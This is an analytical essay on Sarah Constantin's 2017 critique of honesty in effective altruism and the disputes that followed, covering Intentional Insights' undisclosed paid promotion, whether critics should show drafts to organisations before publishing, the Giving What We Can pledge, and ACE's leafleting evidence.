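# Sarah Constantin's "EA Has a Lying Problem" (2017) and the dispute that followed

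## What the essay argued and what prompted it

The mathematician Sarah Constantin published the essay "EA Has a Lying Problem" on her blog, Otium, on 11 January 2017. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with money and careers. Constantin argued that the movement did not value honesty enough. She cited a handful of remarks by members on forums and Facebook, and public claims by some organisations. Five days later she took back part of the essay and conceded that none of the remarks she had quoted was itself a lie, but she stood by the rest.

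In 2017 the philosopher Will MacAskill headed the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the movement's umbrella organisation. CEA included Giving What We Can, which asked people to make a public pledge to donate at least 10% of their income until retirement. One leader said almost 100 people a month were taking the pledge. CEA also included 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation led by Ben Todd, where Robert Wiblin worked. Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) reviewed and recommended animal charities. Leading figures still argued with critics in comment threads, mostly on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Many of the same people also used LessWrong, the central website of the rationalist community, which is concerned with reasoning well.

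Constantin knew the EA world but did not work in it. In her follow-up, *Reply to Criticism on My EA Post*, she wrote that she had never had a close relationship with any EA organisation, though some of those she criticised had done good work for causes she cared about. She also rejected act-utilitarianism, the view that each act should be judged by whether it produces the most good. She called herself a eudaimonistic virtue ethicist, meaning that people behave ethically to have a better life, and that dishonesty predictably damages that life. On this view, someone tempted by a useful-looking lie should trust the general rule over their own estimate of the case. She apologised for not having declared this in the essay, but her two general arguments do not depend on it, since both are addressed to people who judge acts by their consequences.

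Constantin's friend Ben Hoffman (2017) defended the importance of her essay in *Between honesty and perjury*. He also tried to state her charge more precisely and corrected her on one point about the scandal that prompted the essay.

### The Intentional Insights affair

Gleb Tsipursky, a history professor, led Intentional Insights, an organisation that presented itself as part of effective altruism. In 2016 investigators compiled a public record of its conduct, *Concerns with Intentional Insights*, much of which concerns undisclosed payments. In March that year the organisation's contractors, all of whom Tsipursky paid, opened accounts on LessWrong and began leaving vague praise under his posts. None of them mentioned being paid, either in the comments or in the thread where new users introduced themselves. Tsipursky thanked them for their remarks and didn't mention it either.

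A month earlier, Tsipursky had linked to writing by his wife, a co-founder, without noting the connection. The investigators thought that lapse minor, and he said he had learned from it. When a LessWrong user objected that the contractors' praise was misleading, he acknowledged that problem too. The investigators found the same practice on the EA Forum. Their latest examples dated from late August 2016, after public discussion had begun and while they were still drafting.

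Constantin's own summary went further, saying that Tsipursky had used astroturfing (manufactured grassroots support), had "paid for likes and positive comments", and had made false claims about his popularity on social media and his ties to other EA organisations. She wrote that he might also have required employees to "volunteer" large amounts of unpaid work. Hoffman quoted this passage but noted a reader's objection that nobody had properly substantiated the claim about buying likes, since a promoted post can attract both ordinary likes and fake ones from accounts trying to disguise what they are. Hoffman agreed that "paid for likes" was a poor summary. He said Tsipursky had paid to promote his Facebook posts, which had brought in large numbers of fake likes, very plausibly without his intending it. The correction did not affect the complaints that paid staff had liked his posts and praised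 them in comments with little other content, and that Tsipursky had not been forthcoming about how much of this went on, even when people asked him directly.

According to Hoffman, a leader at an EA organisation emailed Tsipursky to ask him to stop claiming its support. When the leader later said publicly that she had sent the email, Tsipursky complained that she had unethically disclosed a private message.

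Constantin credited CEA for repudiating Intentional Insights, and praised a post in which MacAskill argued that the movement needed to clarify its shared values and guard against people who used its name for unethical ends. That response treats the problem as one of outsiders misusing the movement's name, and Constantin was not satisfied with it. She wrote afterwards that the scandal made it reasonable to ask whether one man was responsible or the community was "producing a climate that shelters bullshit artists", and she thought there was enough evidence to suspect the latter. Ray Arnold, who posts as Raemon, took this to be one of her main points. *Building Cooperative Epistemology* (Raemon, 2017) summarised it as the claim that plenty of "high status" people in the movement did similar things, even if to a different degree.

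Hoffman was at first content with how the affair ended. Tsipursky's habit of answering each complaint as narrowly as possible had troubled him. When someone asked Tsipursky to stop using paid promoters and gave an example, he would stop using that promoter on that forum but keep using the same one elsewhere. After reading Constantin's essay, Hoffman began to wonder whether Tsipursky had been sincerely copying the behaviour and ideals of respected leaders. He wrote that the offence had perhaps been to be "dishonest in poor taste", though he said he was unsure.

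He was right to be. People close to the movement had exposed Tsipursky and its umbrella organisation had disowned him, roughly as one would hope in a community with working norms. But this had taken what Hoffman called a "pretty extreme" amount of documentation. The affair gave Constantin a reason to ask about the movement's wider climate, but to answer that question she needed evidence about people the movement still respected.

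### From quotations to a general charge

Most of that evidence came from a single discussion on the EA Forum, where Todd and Wiblin had commented on Alyssa Vance's post about who should and should not take the pledge. By her own account, Constantin quoted remarks like theirs, interpreted the attitude behind them, and claimed that the attitude showed a pervasive problem.

Constantin gave several examples. Todd had suggested that critics show critical posts to the organisation concerned before publishing them. Wiblin, as Constantin understood him, had defended reading the pledge as not morally binding, though he disputed that this was his view. He had also speculated that people on the autism spectrum interpret promises as more binding than others do. Constantin took this as a way of dismissing their concerns, though the person he was answering did not take it that way. Jacy Reese, defending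 his cost-effectiveness estimates for handing out leaflets on behalf of animals, had cited his own intuition along with studies that Constantin thought were evidence against leafleting. ACE had described the evidence for leafleting in a way that could make readers think it was strong. Her last example was Intentional Insights.

Constantin overreached most clearly when she inferred attitudes from quotations. In a passage from the essay reproduced in *Weird Internet Communities* (dubsartur, 2022), she considered whether EA organisations, as they grew, were deliberately seeking less critical and less engaged donors while brushing off serious critics. If so, she feared, they were trying to get "money out of people's weaknesses rather than gaining from their strengths". The worry was conditional, but it relied on the pledge discussion, and elsewhere in the essay she had come close to attributing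 such a strategy to Todd. She withdrew that in the follow-up, writing that his comments did not come close to proving that he wanted to ignore criticism or pander to an uncritical audience, and that she had been wrong to give that impression.

Constantin also set out where her reasoning could fail. She might have misread the quotations, the views might be correctly reported but not bad, or they might be bad but belong only to the few people who had voiced them. A reader can therefore accept her account of one remark and still doubt the general charge, as many of the people who answered her did.

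### The bubble argument

Constantin also argued that exaggeration in a good cause is dangerous even to people who care only about results. She compared it to a financial bubble. Suppose people who want to do the most good make their best guess about how to do it. To get more people to act on that guess, they exaggerate its value to the public and encourage the public to exaggerate it further. Errors in the original judgement then grow without bound, and a popular bad idea ends up with most of the attention and donations. If they criticise one another's best guesses instead, bad ideas quickly lose support and make room for better ones.

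She gave no figures, but a toy model makes the claim easier to examine. Suppose each round of supporters raises the public estimate of a charity's worth by 10%. After ten rounds the estimate is about 2.6 times its starting value, regardless of how good the charity is. If critics also remove half of the gap between the estimate and the charity's true worth in each round, the estimate settles at 25% above the true worth. With the true worth set at 1, the exaggeration (10% of 1.25) and the correction (half of 0.25) are then both 0.125. If the critics remove less than 10% of the gap in each round, the error keeps growing.

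The argument requires that criticism be strong relative to promotion. It does not require everyone to be scrupulous or anyone to lie, since sincere enthusiasm would inflate an estimate just as well. Todd's advice to critics is therefore about more than manners, because anything that makes criticism harder without making praise harder weakens criticism relative to promotion, unless the criticism improves enough to compensate.

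The argument's weak point is its assumption that nothing else corrects the error. A financial bubble ends when buyers want their money back. Donors to a distant charity rarely learn what their money did, so this check is weak, but there are others. Constantin praised 80,000 Hours and GiveWell, a charity evaluator, as unusually transparent, and 80,000 Hours kept a public page of its own mistakes. Whether the movement's estimates were in fact growing unchecked in 2017 is an empirical question, and the closest thing to an example she offered was ACE's claims about leafleting.

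She presented the argument as one of several reasons for a utilitarian to always be honest, not only when a particular calculation favors honesty. Another reason was that people gain a lot from being known as reliable.

### Power now, good later

Her other general argument was that trying to do the most good can turn into seeking power indefinitely. Someone with that aim might sensibly decide to accumulate as much power and money as possible first, so that they could do more good later. But the same reasoning applies at every later stage, so they could always put off doing the good. Taken to an extreme, Constantin argued, this person would act exactly like someone who wanted power for its own sake. On this view, lying to people or hurting them along the way would never count as wrong, because whatever made the person more powerful would seem to serve the eventual good.

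A commenter on the EA Forum disagreed, arguing that people who take power and then use it well are obviously different from people who take it and never let go. The commenter imagined learning tomorrow that a large corporation had been a front for a secretive utilitarian network, which now had enough money to fill every funding gap in effective altruism. At that point, the commenter argued, the good would get done and nobody could confuse the network with ordinary power-seekers. The commenter thought that practical limits would stop the regress in which tomorrow always offers a better moment to start, and that this regress was a general puzzle of decision theory with no special connection to power. The commenter granted that people who seek power on the promise of future benefits are often corrupt or corruptible.

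One reply was that the objection missed the point. The strategy might sometimes work, but announcing it is little evidence that a person will follow through, and the plan encourages them to behave somewhat worse than they need to. In a stronger version of the argument, which the same reply reported with some doubt about how widely it applied, the strategy defeats itself. For instance, a politician who reaches Congress by playing normal party politics may then find it very hard to push reforms far outside what the parties accept.

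The objector replied that effective altruists had reason to trust one another, since most had already made sacrifices with no clear gain to themselves, and asked for psychological evidence that the plan corrupted people like them. The response, which seems the most telling part of the exchange, was that sacrifices are a sign of altruism but not of effectiveness. On this view, the main danger was that the movement would lower its intellectual standards to grow faster, which harms an intellectual movement far more than other groups, and not that members would turn out to have been wicked all along.

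The objector was right on the narrow point that power eventually spent on good ends differs from power that never is. But observers have to decide whom to trust before they can see how the power is used, and while it is being accumulated the two can look alike. The reply about standards also makes the argument stronger, because it needs no theory of anyone's hidden motives and leads back to the bubble. The objector still had two reservations, which nobody in the exchange resolved. One was that heavy social punishment for too little rigour, but none for too little growth, could push the movement too far the other way. The other was that a blog post with some anecdotes was enough to justify looking into a problem but not to establish its cause.

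### The first week

Constantin published the essay on 11 January 2017, according to the date in its original web address, which Nathan Young (2022) linked in *EA has a lying problem*. A copy on another of Constantin's sites has 17 January in its address. Hoffman posted a link to the essay on LessWrong on 11 January, where it received 28 points and 34 comments, and Raemon published his reply on the EA Forum the same day. Readers were commenting on Hoffman's own post by 13 January, and Constantin published a follow-up on 16 January.

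## Should critics show their work to an organisation first?

The advice that troubled Constantin was a reply to *Contra the Giving What We Can pledge* (Vance 2016), a December 2016 EA Forum post arguing that many people should not take the pledge. Todd thought the discussion was good but wrote that none of the criticisms was new to him, and that people at CEA had discussed all of them in some depth. He said that CEA had perhaps failed to communicate this, but that such issues took a lot of effort to explain outside the organisation, and explaining them often didn't seem the best use of time, "but maybe that's wrong". He concluded that critics should show their posts to the organisation before publishing. If it had already dealt with a problem, or planned to, public criticism would burden it about as much and achieve less.

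A reader asked why explaining these things was so difficult. Todd answered that the topics were sensitive and complex, so writing about them well took a long time, and it was easy to be misunderstood or "make the organisation look bad". He said the benefits might be small, since public answers did not directly help growth or fundraising, and very few new pledges came from places like the forum. People could ask whether Giving What We Can had considered a question, he said, and it would probably answer publicly if enough of them asked the same one. It also published fairly long reviews of its strategy every six to twelve months.

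Hoffman replied to Todd in the thread under Vance's post. As he understood Todd, Giving What We Can was too busy to write up most of the considerations about its pledge, yet people who discussed them publicly without checking first were doing harm. To Hoffman, this seemed to mean that nobody should criticise the pledge without permission. Todd called this a straw man. He said that public criticism had downsides and so was sometimes harmful, and that talking to the organisation first reduced the harm. But he said critics didn't need anyone's permission. Hoffman also pointed out that Vance had been discussing the pledge itself, which was already public and resembled pledges that other organisations promoted.

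### The "marks" passage and Todd's answer

Constantin read the advice much as Hoffman had at first. In a passage that Hoffman reproduced, she summarised Todd's position as not wanting to respond to criticism and preferring that people not make it in public. She wrote that Coca-Cola doesn't answer everyone on the internet who says Coke is unhealthy, but its chief executive doesn't go around shushing critics either.

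Constantin then turned to the attitude she saw behind the advice, a policy of growing without worrying much about direction. She gave what she called an uncharitable reading of it: "c'mon, guys, our marketing doesn't have to satisfy you, it's for the marks!" A mark is the target of a con. Calling the reading uncharitable did little to soften it, because Todd had said nothing of the kind.

Todd replied in the comments that the 80,000 Hours career guide set out what the organisation believed even where this could make it look bad, as with its view that the risks from artificial intelligence were important. He said the organisation welcomed criticism and published its mistakes, and he regretted that his remarks might have discouraged important criticism. His point had been that the harm public criticism can do should be weighed against its benefits. In extreme cases, he wrote, "memorable criticism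 that turned out to be false or unfounded" had destroyed organisations, though he gave no example. He argued that talking to the organisation first could reduce the harm, because a critic could find out whether it had already written on the topic and whether they had understood the issue. He said this did not mean asking for permission, and noted that GiveWell showed charities its reviews before publishing them and the charities did not always like the result.

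Constantin withdrew the suggestion of a deliberate strategy and accepted that Todd was not against criticism in general. She wrote that it was probably fairer to say he opposed adversarial criticism and preferred cooperative criticism. She also regretted framing his view as "EA Leader says criticizing EA orgs is harmful to the movement", which she called exaggeration for effect.

Constantin rejected the advice to show organisations criticism before publishing it. Journalists check quotations with their sources, but she thought a blog post was closer to a turn in a long conversation, and the public record already showed who had said what. She argued that checking every mention of the pledge with Giving What We Can would make extra work for both sides and favour critics on good terms with the organisations. A political reporter who relied on a good relationship with the White House would have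 a conflict of interest, and she saw the same danger in critics who came away from a private talk reassured that a leader's "heart's in the right place". In her view, people sceptical of the whole movement had no reason to protect its reputation. She thought an organisation that says or does something objectionable in public should expect public criticism, without necessarily seeing it first.

Constantin's own essay is an awkward case for that rule, because the record showed what Todd had written but not what he meant. As she acknowledged, critics don't necessarily know this without further discussion. If she had sent him the draft, he would presumably have told her that he didn't want to pander to an uncritical audience, and she might not have published the "marks" passage. But she corrected herself within five days, and readers could see both the accusation and the answer.

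### Hoffman's argument from the courtroom

Hoffman's case against Todd's advice, which did not depend on Todd's motives, began with a disagreement about a New York Times article on school vouchers, headlined "Free Market For Education: Economists Generally Don't Buy It". The article reported that only a third of economists on a Chicago panel thought vouchers would make students better off. The figure was 36%, but only 19% disagreed, so about two-thirds of those who took a side favoured vouchers. Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, thought the article deceptive and hoped for a correction. The economics writer Noah Smith replied that there was nothing to correct, because the article contained no incorrect statement.

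Hoffman thought they were applying different standards. Smith asked only for literal accuracy, which works well enough in a court. Each side may select the facts that help it, because the other side has the motive and opportunity to supply what is missing. A neutral judge makes sure both are heard, the same rules of evidence apply to each, and limits on appeals stop a party from bringing the same case repeatedly. Newspaper readers lack these protections, so if only one side speaks, it can mislead them without a single false sentence. Hoffman later added that most casual readers seemed to have drawn the false conclusion that Alexander predicted.

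Hoffman argued that without an opposing side, readers have to rely on the speaker's intent to inform them honestly of the relevant evidence on all sides. They can't observe this intent directly, so they must infer it from the cases they can check. Someone caught leaving out awkward evidence therefore deserves less trust in general, even after fixing the omission. If people are satisfied whenever someone corrects what they have caught, they only teach that person to be more careful not to get caught.

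By this argument, Todd's advice would discourage criticism, because critics would have to consult the organisation before publishing and supporters would not. Suppose outsiders have ten true, favourable things to report about a charity and ten true, unfavourable ones, and the extra work stops critics from publishing four of the unfavourable ones. Readers then see ten points in favour and six against, all accurate, and come away with too high an opinion of the charity. Hoffman wrote that an organisation asking for such a rule is either claiming a right to misinform or promising to be so forthcoming that the missing criticism won't matter. But it can't keep that promise if it is too busy to answer the criticisms its audience would find relevant.

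He thought Todd sincerely believed the policy would have better results, and that many others in the movement would agree. He did not accuse Todd of consciously claiming a right to lie. He objected to asking only critics to show their work first, not to the practice itself. He would give 80,000 Hours plenty of time to read anything he wrote about its internal affairs, even if mostly favourable, because he didn't want to be "embarrassingly wrong". In the forum thread, he granted that a tax does less harm than a ban and can be worthwhile if it achieves something good enough, though he doubted that this one did.

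That concession makes the dispute partly a question of fact. In the toy example, all the lost criticism was true. If prior review mainly removed mistakes, readers would be better informed even though the rule was unequal. Hoffman leaves out this possibility when he presents a choice between a right to misinform and a promise of exceptional candour. He also gives Todd little credit for saying that people could ask Giving What We Can their questions directly, although a private answer doesn't inform other readers.

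### The case for checking first

Raemon broadly shared Constantin's concerns but thought that showing critical pieces to their subjects first was necessary for a good culture of discussion. The organisation might already have answered a similar criticism, in which case the critic should read the answer and say something new. The critic might have misunderstood its reasons, especially when working from an offhand Facebook comment, since people tend to engage with weaker versions of views they dislike. Or the critic might be wrong, and a public error could damage a project that many people were trying to coordinate on. Controversial posts also spread, so one might be a stranger's first encounter with effective altruism. Raemon thought Todd's remarks were "totally fine". He said that everyone's time was limited, and that critics who demanded some of it should put in effort of their own. But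 he didn't think they had to wait indefinitely for an answer, and suggested a week.

A long comment under Raemon's post, apparently by Gregory Lewis, defended holding criticism to a somewhat higher standard than praise, because its writer thought bad criticism does much more harm on average than bad praise. He found it somewhat ironic that the best evidence for Todd's remark about the downsides of criticism came from a post that unjustly attacked Todd for making it. He had himself shown criticism to the organisation first in the investigation of Intentional Insights, and again with an unpublished piece on MIRI, which researches AI safety. But he thought nobody should ignore criticism merely because its author had skipped this step. He also thought it might have been unwise for the head of one part of CEA to raise the matter when the criticism concerned another part.

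The argument depends mostly on the claim about relative downsides, which the comment presented as an impression. Young later described a similar imbalance: criticism often stays in people's minds too long, while praise can fade too quickly. He added that criticism is hard to write and burdensome to give, which counts against making it harder. Another commenter in 2017 admitted accepting compliments that took someone two minutes while expecting critics to "do their homework", and decided this was a bad habit. Careless praise also spreads through a community, and members who feel warmly about its organisations may be less likely to challenge it. The commenter decided to phrase compliments as carefully as criticisms and to speak up when a compliment seemed wrong. That would remove the unequal treatment Hoffman complained of without lowering the standard for critics.

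### What criticism costs the critic

The comment with the most support under Raemon's post was apparently by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, since another reader thanked the writer as Jacob and he listed the essay *Another Critique of Effective Altruism* among his own. He agreed with Hoffman about the unequal standard and said that he had several criticisms of the movement he was unlikely to share. To avoid unacceptable social consequences, he would have to water them down heavily or spend so long writing carefully that the effort wouldn't be worthwhile. He wrote that Constantin could have improved her post, but that the same is true of almost any blog post unless the author spends more than 20 hours on it.

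One reply said that at least a dozen people were in the same position, and another commenter reported feeling the same. Someone else was surprised, because earlier critics had received a lot of praise. The first writer answered that he would expect praise too if he had spent a lot of time on the criticism. This seems right, and it makes well-received critiques less reassuring, because they come from people who were willing to spend that time. Another reply distinguished criticism of the movement in general from criticism of particular people or organisations, and said that the significant social penalties seemed to come from the second kind.

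These are reports from a few people in one thread, and "at least a dozen" was one person's estimate. They also concern criticism in general, so they don't show how many posts a prior-review rule would prevent. Sharing a draft in advance might make publication less unpleasant for a critic on good terms with an organisation, but if the critic depends on the same people for work or friends, it gives them a chance to object before anyone else has seen the argument. The writer did not think effective altruism was worse than most groups at accepting criticism, but he thought some did much better, such as parts of academia where people at seminars could criticise a speaker's ideas almost as harshly as they liked.

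### From a week's notice to a recommended practice

The advice was still current in 2023, when Kaufman's *Run Posts By Orgs* proposed that critics generally give organisations a draft and about a week to prepare a reply, unless the matter was very time-sensitive. Otherwise, Kaufman argued, staff must either drop other work to respond or accept that many people will read the criticism and never see the answer. Critics would not have to change the draft or discuss it privately, and could refuse repeated requests for more time. Kaufman pointed to a recent critique of the Happier Lives Institute's estimates of the effects of therapy. Its author had shared it with the institute in advance, and the institute published a detailed reply at the same time.

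Kaufman accepted that the norm would mean losing "a few good posts", because some people, himself included, find it hard to finish a piece they can't publish straight away, but he still thought it worthwhile. He later found Raemon's 2017 comment and linked to it as a similar proposal. After a reader objected that some organisations act in bad faith, he added an exception for critics who fear retaliation or have had a bad experience with the organisation.

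Sarah Levin replied under Kaufman's post that organisations had to earn the courtesy of seeing criticism in advance. Levin would send a draft to GiveWell, which had engaged with past critics on technical points and even awarded large cash prizes, but not to CEA, which by Levin's account had broken a request for confidentiality to prepare a hostile public reply. Kaufman was also unusually well connected and so better protected than most critics. In the LessWrong discussion of *Run Posts By Orgs*, someone from Lightcone, which runs the site, said that nobody needed to check with Lightcone before criticising its work. Someone replied that unannounced criticism would still have a downside for Lightcone, so a critic who cared about spreading accurate information might reasonably check anyway.

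Within six months Lightcone was on the other side of the question. Ben Pace, who worked there, had spent months investigating Nonlinear, a small organisation in the movement, after hearing complaints from two former employees. Less than a week before he planned to publish, he sent Nonlinear a list of concerns. About 60 hours before publication he spoke to its founders for three hours. They said the list contained exaggerations and fabrications and asked for a week to assemble their evidence. Pace and his colleague Oliver Habryka refused. The founders then threatened to sue for defamation if they were not given the week, and Habryka treated the threat as intimidation that justified publishing at once. Pace published the post on 7 September 2023. Nonlinear published its full response, which contested most of the claims, on 12 December.

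Both sides could find support in what happened. A community member who saw the draft the day before publication warned of errors, and Pace corrected some of them. Messages disputing another claim arrived two hours before the deadline, and Lightcone decided it was too late to change the text. The hurried review caught mistakes, and a longer one would probably have caught more. But the full response took three months, so a week would not have been enough. Kaufman's exception for retaliation could not settle the disagreement either, because a critic may see a threat to sue as retaliation, while people who expect to be harmed by false claims may see it as self-defence.

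A blogger who posts as Elizabeth had worried that organisations would not comment until a post was nearly finished and that consulting them would take a lot of time. Elizabeth contacted organisations 14 times, mostly by email, with a fairly crude draft. Ten of these messages had received a reply by the start of the next day, more than half of those within a few hours. The speed is encouraging, but this is one critic's experience and does not show how useful the replies were. Vetted Causes, a group that reviews charities, published its first two reviews without contacting the charities, then asked the forum how it could contact them while meeting its own concerns. One answer was to send a finished review with a fixed publication date, invite factual corrections, and publish the charity's reply alongside it.

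The EA Forum's moderators later adopted a softer version of Kaufman's proposal. They encouraged critics to contact their subjects in almost all cases and to allow enough time for a reply to appear with the post. They did not ask this of ordinary critical comments, and they changed "norm" to "practice" in places to clarify that they were not setting new forum norms. They said they would not ban users or remove posts unless someone broke one of the forum's existing strong norms. They also offered to contact the organisation on the critic's behalf, which shifts some of the burden Hoffman described from the critic to the forum. If having to contact the organisation would stop someone from posting, they advised posting without doing so. One reader objected that few people would use this exemption, because admitting that an email was too much trouble makes a critic look lazy, and that critics who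 give up never get to explain why.

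## What the public was told: the giving pledge and the leafleting figures

People who took the pledge promised to donate their 10% "for the rest of my life or until the day I retire", to whichever organisations could use it best. *Contra the Giving What We Can pledge* argued that this was too long a promise for the people making it. Vance recalled that about half of them were students when they signed, so many were committing to fifty years or more. They knew very little about their lives in 2040, and 80,000 Hours was encouraging them to consider large career changes. One reader pointed out that the 10% didn't apply to students while they were studying. That made the first few years easier, but they still promised before they knew what they would earn.

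Vance also objected to asking everyone for the same percentage. Economists often assume that the benefit of money rises with the logarithm of income. On that assumption, giving away 10% reduces everyone's wellbeing by the same amount (ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105 units), whether they earn $30,000 or $300,000. But the richer person's donation does ten times as much good. Vance concluded that the pledge led most people to give too much and a few large donors to give too little. A defender replied that 10% was only a baseline and that he had pledged 20% himself.

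### Leaving the pledge

According to Vance, Wiblin responded to the worry about making a lifelong promise by saying he would "un-take" the pledge if he stopped thinking that giving 10% a year was the best choice. Wiblin compared the pledge to marriage, where people promise to stay together but may divorce if the marriage becomes too harmful. Vance objected that the pledge's wording made no provision for leaving.

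Constantin thought Wiblin's answer showed a cavalier attitude to promises, and she didn't withdraw this in her follow-up. Some commenters had defended him by saying that he thought breaking promises was acceptable only in extreme cases. Constantin accepted that such an exception need not be casual, since Jewish ritual law allows people to break a commandment to save a life and still takes the commandments seriously. Her complaint was about how people make promises. She argued that people who take a lifelong pledge seriously will first ask whether they are ready for it, and will sometimes decide that they aren't. If nobody needs to hesitate because they can always stop later, the pledge isn't a particularly strong commitment.

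Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised the related objection that a promise is empty if people keep it only when they still want to. MacAskill thought the pledge gave people a very significant reason to keep donating, but not an overriding one, and he promised a clarification.

Suppose a pledger earns $60,000 and gives $6,000 a year, and then her income halves. Because the pledge is a percentage, she now owes $3,000 and has $27,000 left. If she can live on $24,000 but now thinks the $3,000 would do more good spent on a training course, Wiblin's reported answer lets her leave the pledge. This case troubled Christiano because the pledger would give only in the years when she would have given anyway. On MacAskill's view, she should normally keep donating, because the pledge is a very significant reason to give and a modest improvement in her plans doesn't outweigh it.

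If her unavoidable bills come to $29,000, both MacAskill's view and the marriage comparison allow her to stop giving. Only someone who thinks promises are absolute would insist that she give the $3,000. The real disagreement is therefore about the training course, and the marriage comparison doesn't settle it, because few people think a spouse may leave just because they have found a slightly better option. Constantin would have questioned her years earlier, when she was deciding whether to sign.

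Hoffman's *The Quaker and the Parselmouth* offered a way to put these positions on one scale. He argued that nobody can guarantee every promise, so it makes more sense to assign a weight to keeping one's word. In the example, the pledger stops when her reasons for stopping outweigh her promise. The promise's weight is close to zero in the answer Vance reported, high for MacAskill and infinite for an absolutist. Any of these could work as a personal rule, but people reading a public pledge need to know roughly which one its signatories have in mind.

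According to Vance, Giving What We Can's homepage displayed the number of pledgers in 72-point type and totalled possible donations up to about 2060. A pledger who gave $6,000 every year would give $240,000 over 40 years. If 5% of such pledgers left each year, the average would be about $105,000. The 5% is invented, but the gap between the two figures shows how much a long-range total depends on whether people feel free to leave.

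A looser reading of the pledge may encourage more people to sign, and none of them has to ruin themselves to keep their word. But it also weakens the reason for using such strong language. When someone said the wording was meant to strengthen the commitment, Hoffman asked how it did that, and whether the effect would last if people didn't see the pledge as binding. One commenter under Raemon's post worried that softening the word "pledge" could make it harder to make absolute commitments later, and suggested separate names for a promise that others rely on and a public statement meant mainly to motivate oneself.

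Wiblin mentioned autism while explaining why people read the pledge so differently. Constantin objected that the remark treated a disagreement as a medical symptom, which made the disagreement easy to dismiss, and that many people use "autistic" as an insult. Michael Dickens, who had published his own arguments against the pledge a month before Vance, didn't think the remark was dismissive. It can be read as a guess about where an intuition comes from, which wouldn't show that the intuition is wrong. But if Wiblin's guess was right, some of the people being asked to sign would understand the pledge's wording more strictly than he did, and that was a reason to spell out what it meant.

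### "Among the strongest bodies of evidence"

The leafleting dispute was about a claim in a 2014 report on the web by Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE). ACE called the existing evidence on leafleting "among the strongest bodies of evidence bearing on animal advocacy methods". In the same section, it wrote that this evidence consisted of many anecdotes and two quantitative studies.

The Humane League and Farm Sanctuary, two animal charities, ran one of the studies in autumn 2012. They gave leaflets to students at two large universities and returned two to three months later to survey those who remembered receiving one. Of nearly 490 respondents, 16 said they had stopped eating red meat, 8 chicken and 5 fish. Only one had stopped eating all three. The study had no control group, so nobody could tell how many would have changed their diets anyway.

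Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) turned these answers into a conversion rate by taking the smallest of the three numbers. If 16 people gave up red meat, 8 chicken and 5 fish, one can "patch together" five complete vegetarians, or about 1% of the sample. ACE's statistical interval of 0.4% to 2.2% accounted for chance in who was surveyed, but not for the possibility that people who changed their diets were more likely to remember the leaflet, or that respondents told the researchers what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

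ACE's estimate was more cautious than some of the publicity. Faunalytics' *The Powerful Impact Of College Leafleting* reported that 2% of recipients had become vegetarian or pescatarian, and VegNews' *leaflets effective in swaying views on eating meat* said that every two leaflets saved at least one animal. The one student who reported giving up all meat was 0.2% of the sample, so the same survey could yield a rate of 0.2%, 1% or 2%, depending on how one counted.

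ACE ran the other study itself, on ten campuses in autumn 2013, and tried to add the missing control group. Volunteers alternated between leaflets promoting a vegetarian diet and leaflets about puppy mills, which weren't expected to affect what anyone ate. Seven to nine weeks later, surveyors showed passing students pictures of several leaflets and asked which they had received. ACE expected the two groups to be about the same size, but 123 people remembered a vegetarian leaflet, 23 remembered only the puppy-mill one, and 477 remembered neither.

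Since 23 people were far too few for a useful comparison, ACE also compared the 123 who remembered a vegetarian leaflet with the 477 who remembered no leaflet. In the first group, 6% had stopped eating red meat and 4% poultry, while the second group showed almost no net change. Both differences were statistically significant. But this was no longer a randomised comparison, because the groups depended on what students remembered, and their memories were poor. Five reported receiving a leaflet that ACE had made up for the survey. ACE found no significant difference between the groups in how much their overall meat consumption had changed.

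ACE's claim could still be true, because "among the strongest" is a comparison, and two flawed studies can be the best evidence in a field where most methods have none. One commenter compared it to someone with no real painkillers offering an ineffective pill as "the strongest painkiller I have". Readers deciding where to give money want to know whether leaflets work, and ACE's sentence suggested that it had good evidence that they did. The sentence therefore fails Hoffman's standard of intent to inform, even if every word is accurate.

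Jacy Reese's defence of his leafleting estimates raised a similar problem, because he counted his intuition as part of the evidence. Constantin later said that he might just have worded this ambiguously and that she was willing to concede it wasn't a big deal. There is a case for counting intuition. Sentience Institute's *speculation and intuition as evidence* argued that an expert's judgement may be more reliable than some of the experiments in animal advocacy, and that even a heavily discounted result can help a charity choose between two programmes. But intuitions about leaflets mostly come from watching people respond to them, which can mislead. Faunalytics' *The Impact Of Leaflets* described a controlled study that found "little to no impact" on consumption, yet produced anecdotes of leaflets changing people's minds.

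### Warnings and the reply

Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) had acknowledged that the evidence was weak before Constantin wrote her essay. In the design for its 2013 study, ACE said it wanted to correct the mismatch between its "strong recommendation" of leafleting and the "weak data" behind it. In its review of Vegan Outreach, the largest distributor of leaflets, ACE said that the charity had relied too heavily on poor evidence. An ACE board member wrote that he had been urging more scepticism about the numbers for years. In December 2016 the critic Harrison Nathan publicly attacked the leafleting research, and ACE answered common critiques in a blog post the same month. But the assessment on the 2014 page still opened with the same sentence.

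In 2015 a Slate Star Codex post suggested that meat eaters could offset the harm they caused by donating to animal charities, and used ACE's figures to calculate how much they would need to give. Any error in those figures makes the calculated donation wrong too. If someone wants to spare 30 animals a year and each dollar spares ten, they need to give $3. If it takes $10 to spare one animal, they need to give $300, and if leaflets have no effect, no donation to leafleting is enough. A commenter thought that the post might have understated the necessary donations by several orders of magnitude.

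ACE replied formally on 13 January 2017, in the comments under Raemon's post. It denied any intent to deceive but accepted that it had failed to communicate how uncertain its leafleting estimates were. It had assumed that interested readers would read the whole report and see the caveats. ACE added a longer disclaimer at the top of the page and new entries to its list of mistakes. It also removed its impact calculator, which had let donors enter a donation amount and see high and low estimates of how many animals the donation would spare.

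One critic responded that if the estimates weren't ACE's best judgement of what a donation would achieve, they were wrong, and managing readers' expectations wouldn't fix them. Another member of staff answered that the research team had understood the problems in 2014, but the communications staff, himself included, had not explained them clearly. In 2015 and 2016 ACE had expressed its reservations when leafleting came up, but nobody had updated the old page. He maintained that ACE had used the upper and lower bounds sensibly in its own work.

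Before the formal reply, a commenter suspected that Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) would have corrected the page much sooner if the error had made leafleting look worse than it was. Nobody could test this, but it is a more serious charge than carelessness, because an evaluator that delays only bad news will mislead people even without intending to. The board member blamed overwork, excitement about the early studies and too little scepticism. ACE later came close to conceding the possibility in its *Response to a Recent Critique of Our Research*, where it called the delay a mistake and said it could not rule out subconscious bias in how it had chosen to measure the results. It also said that relying so little on its own study might have been an error.

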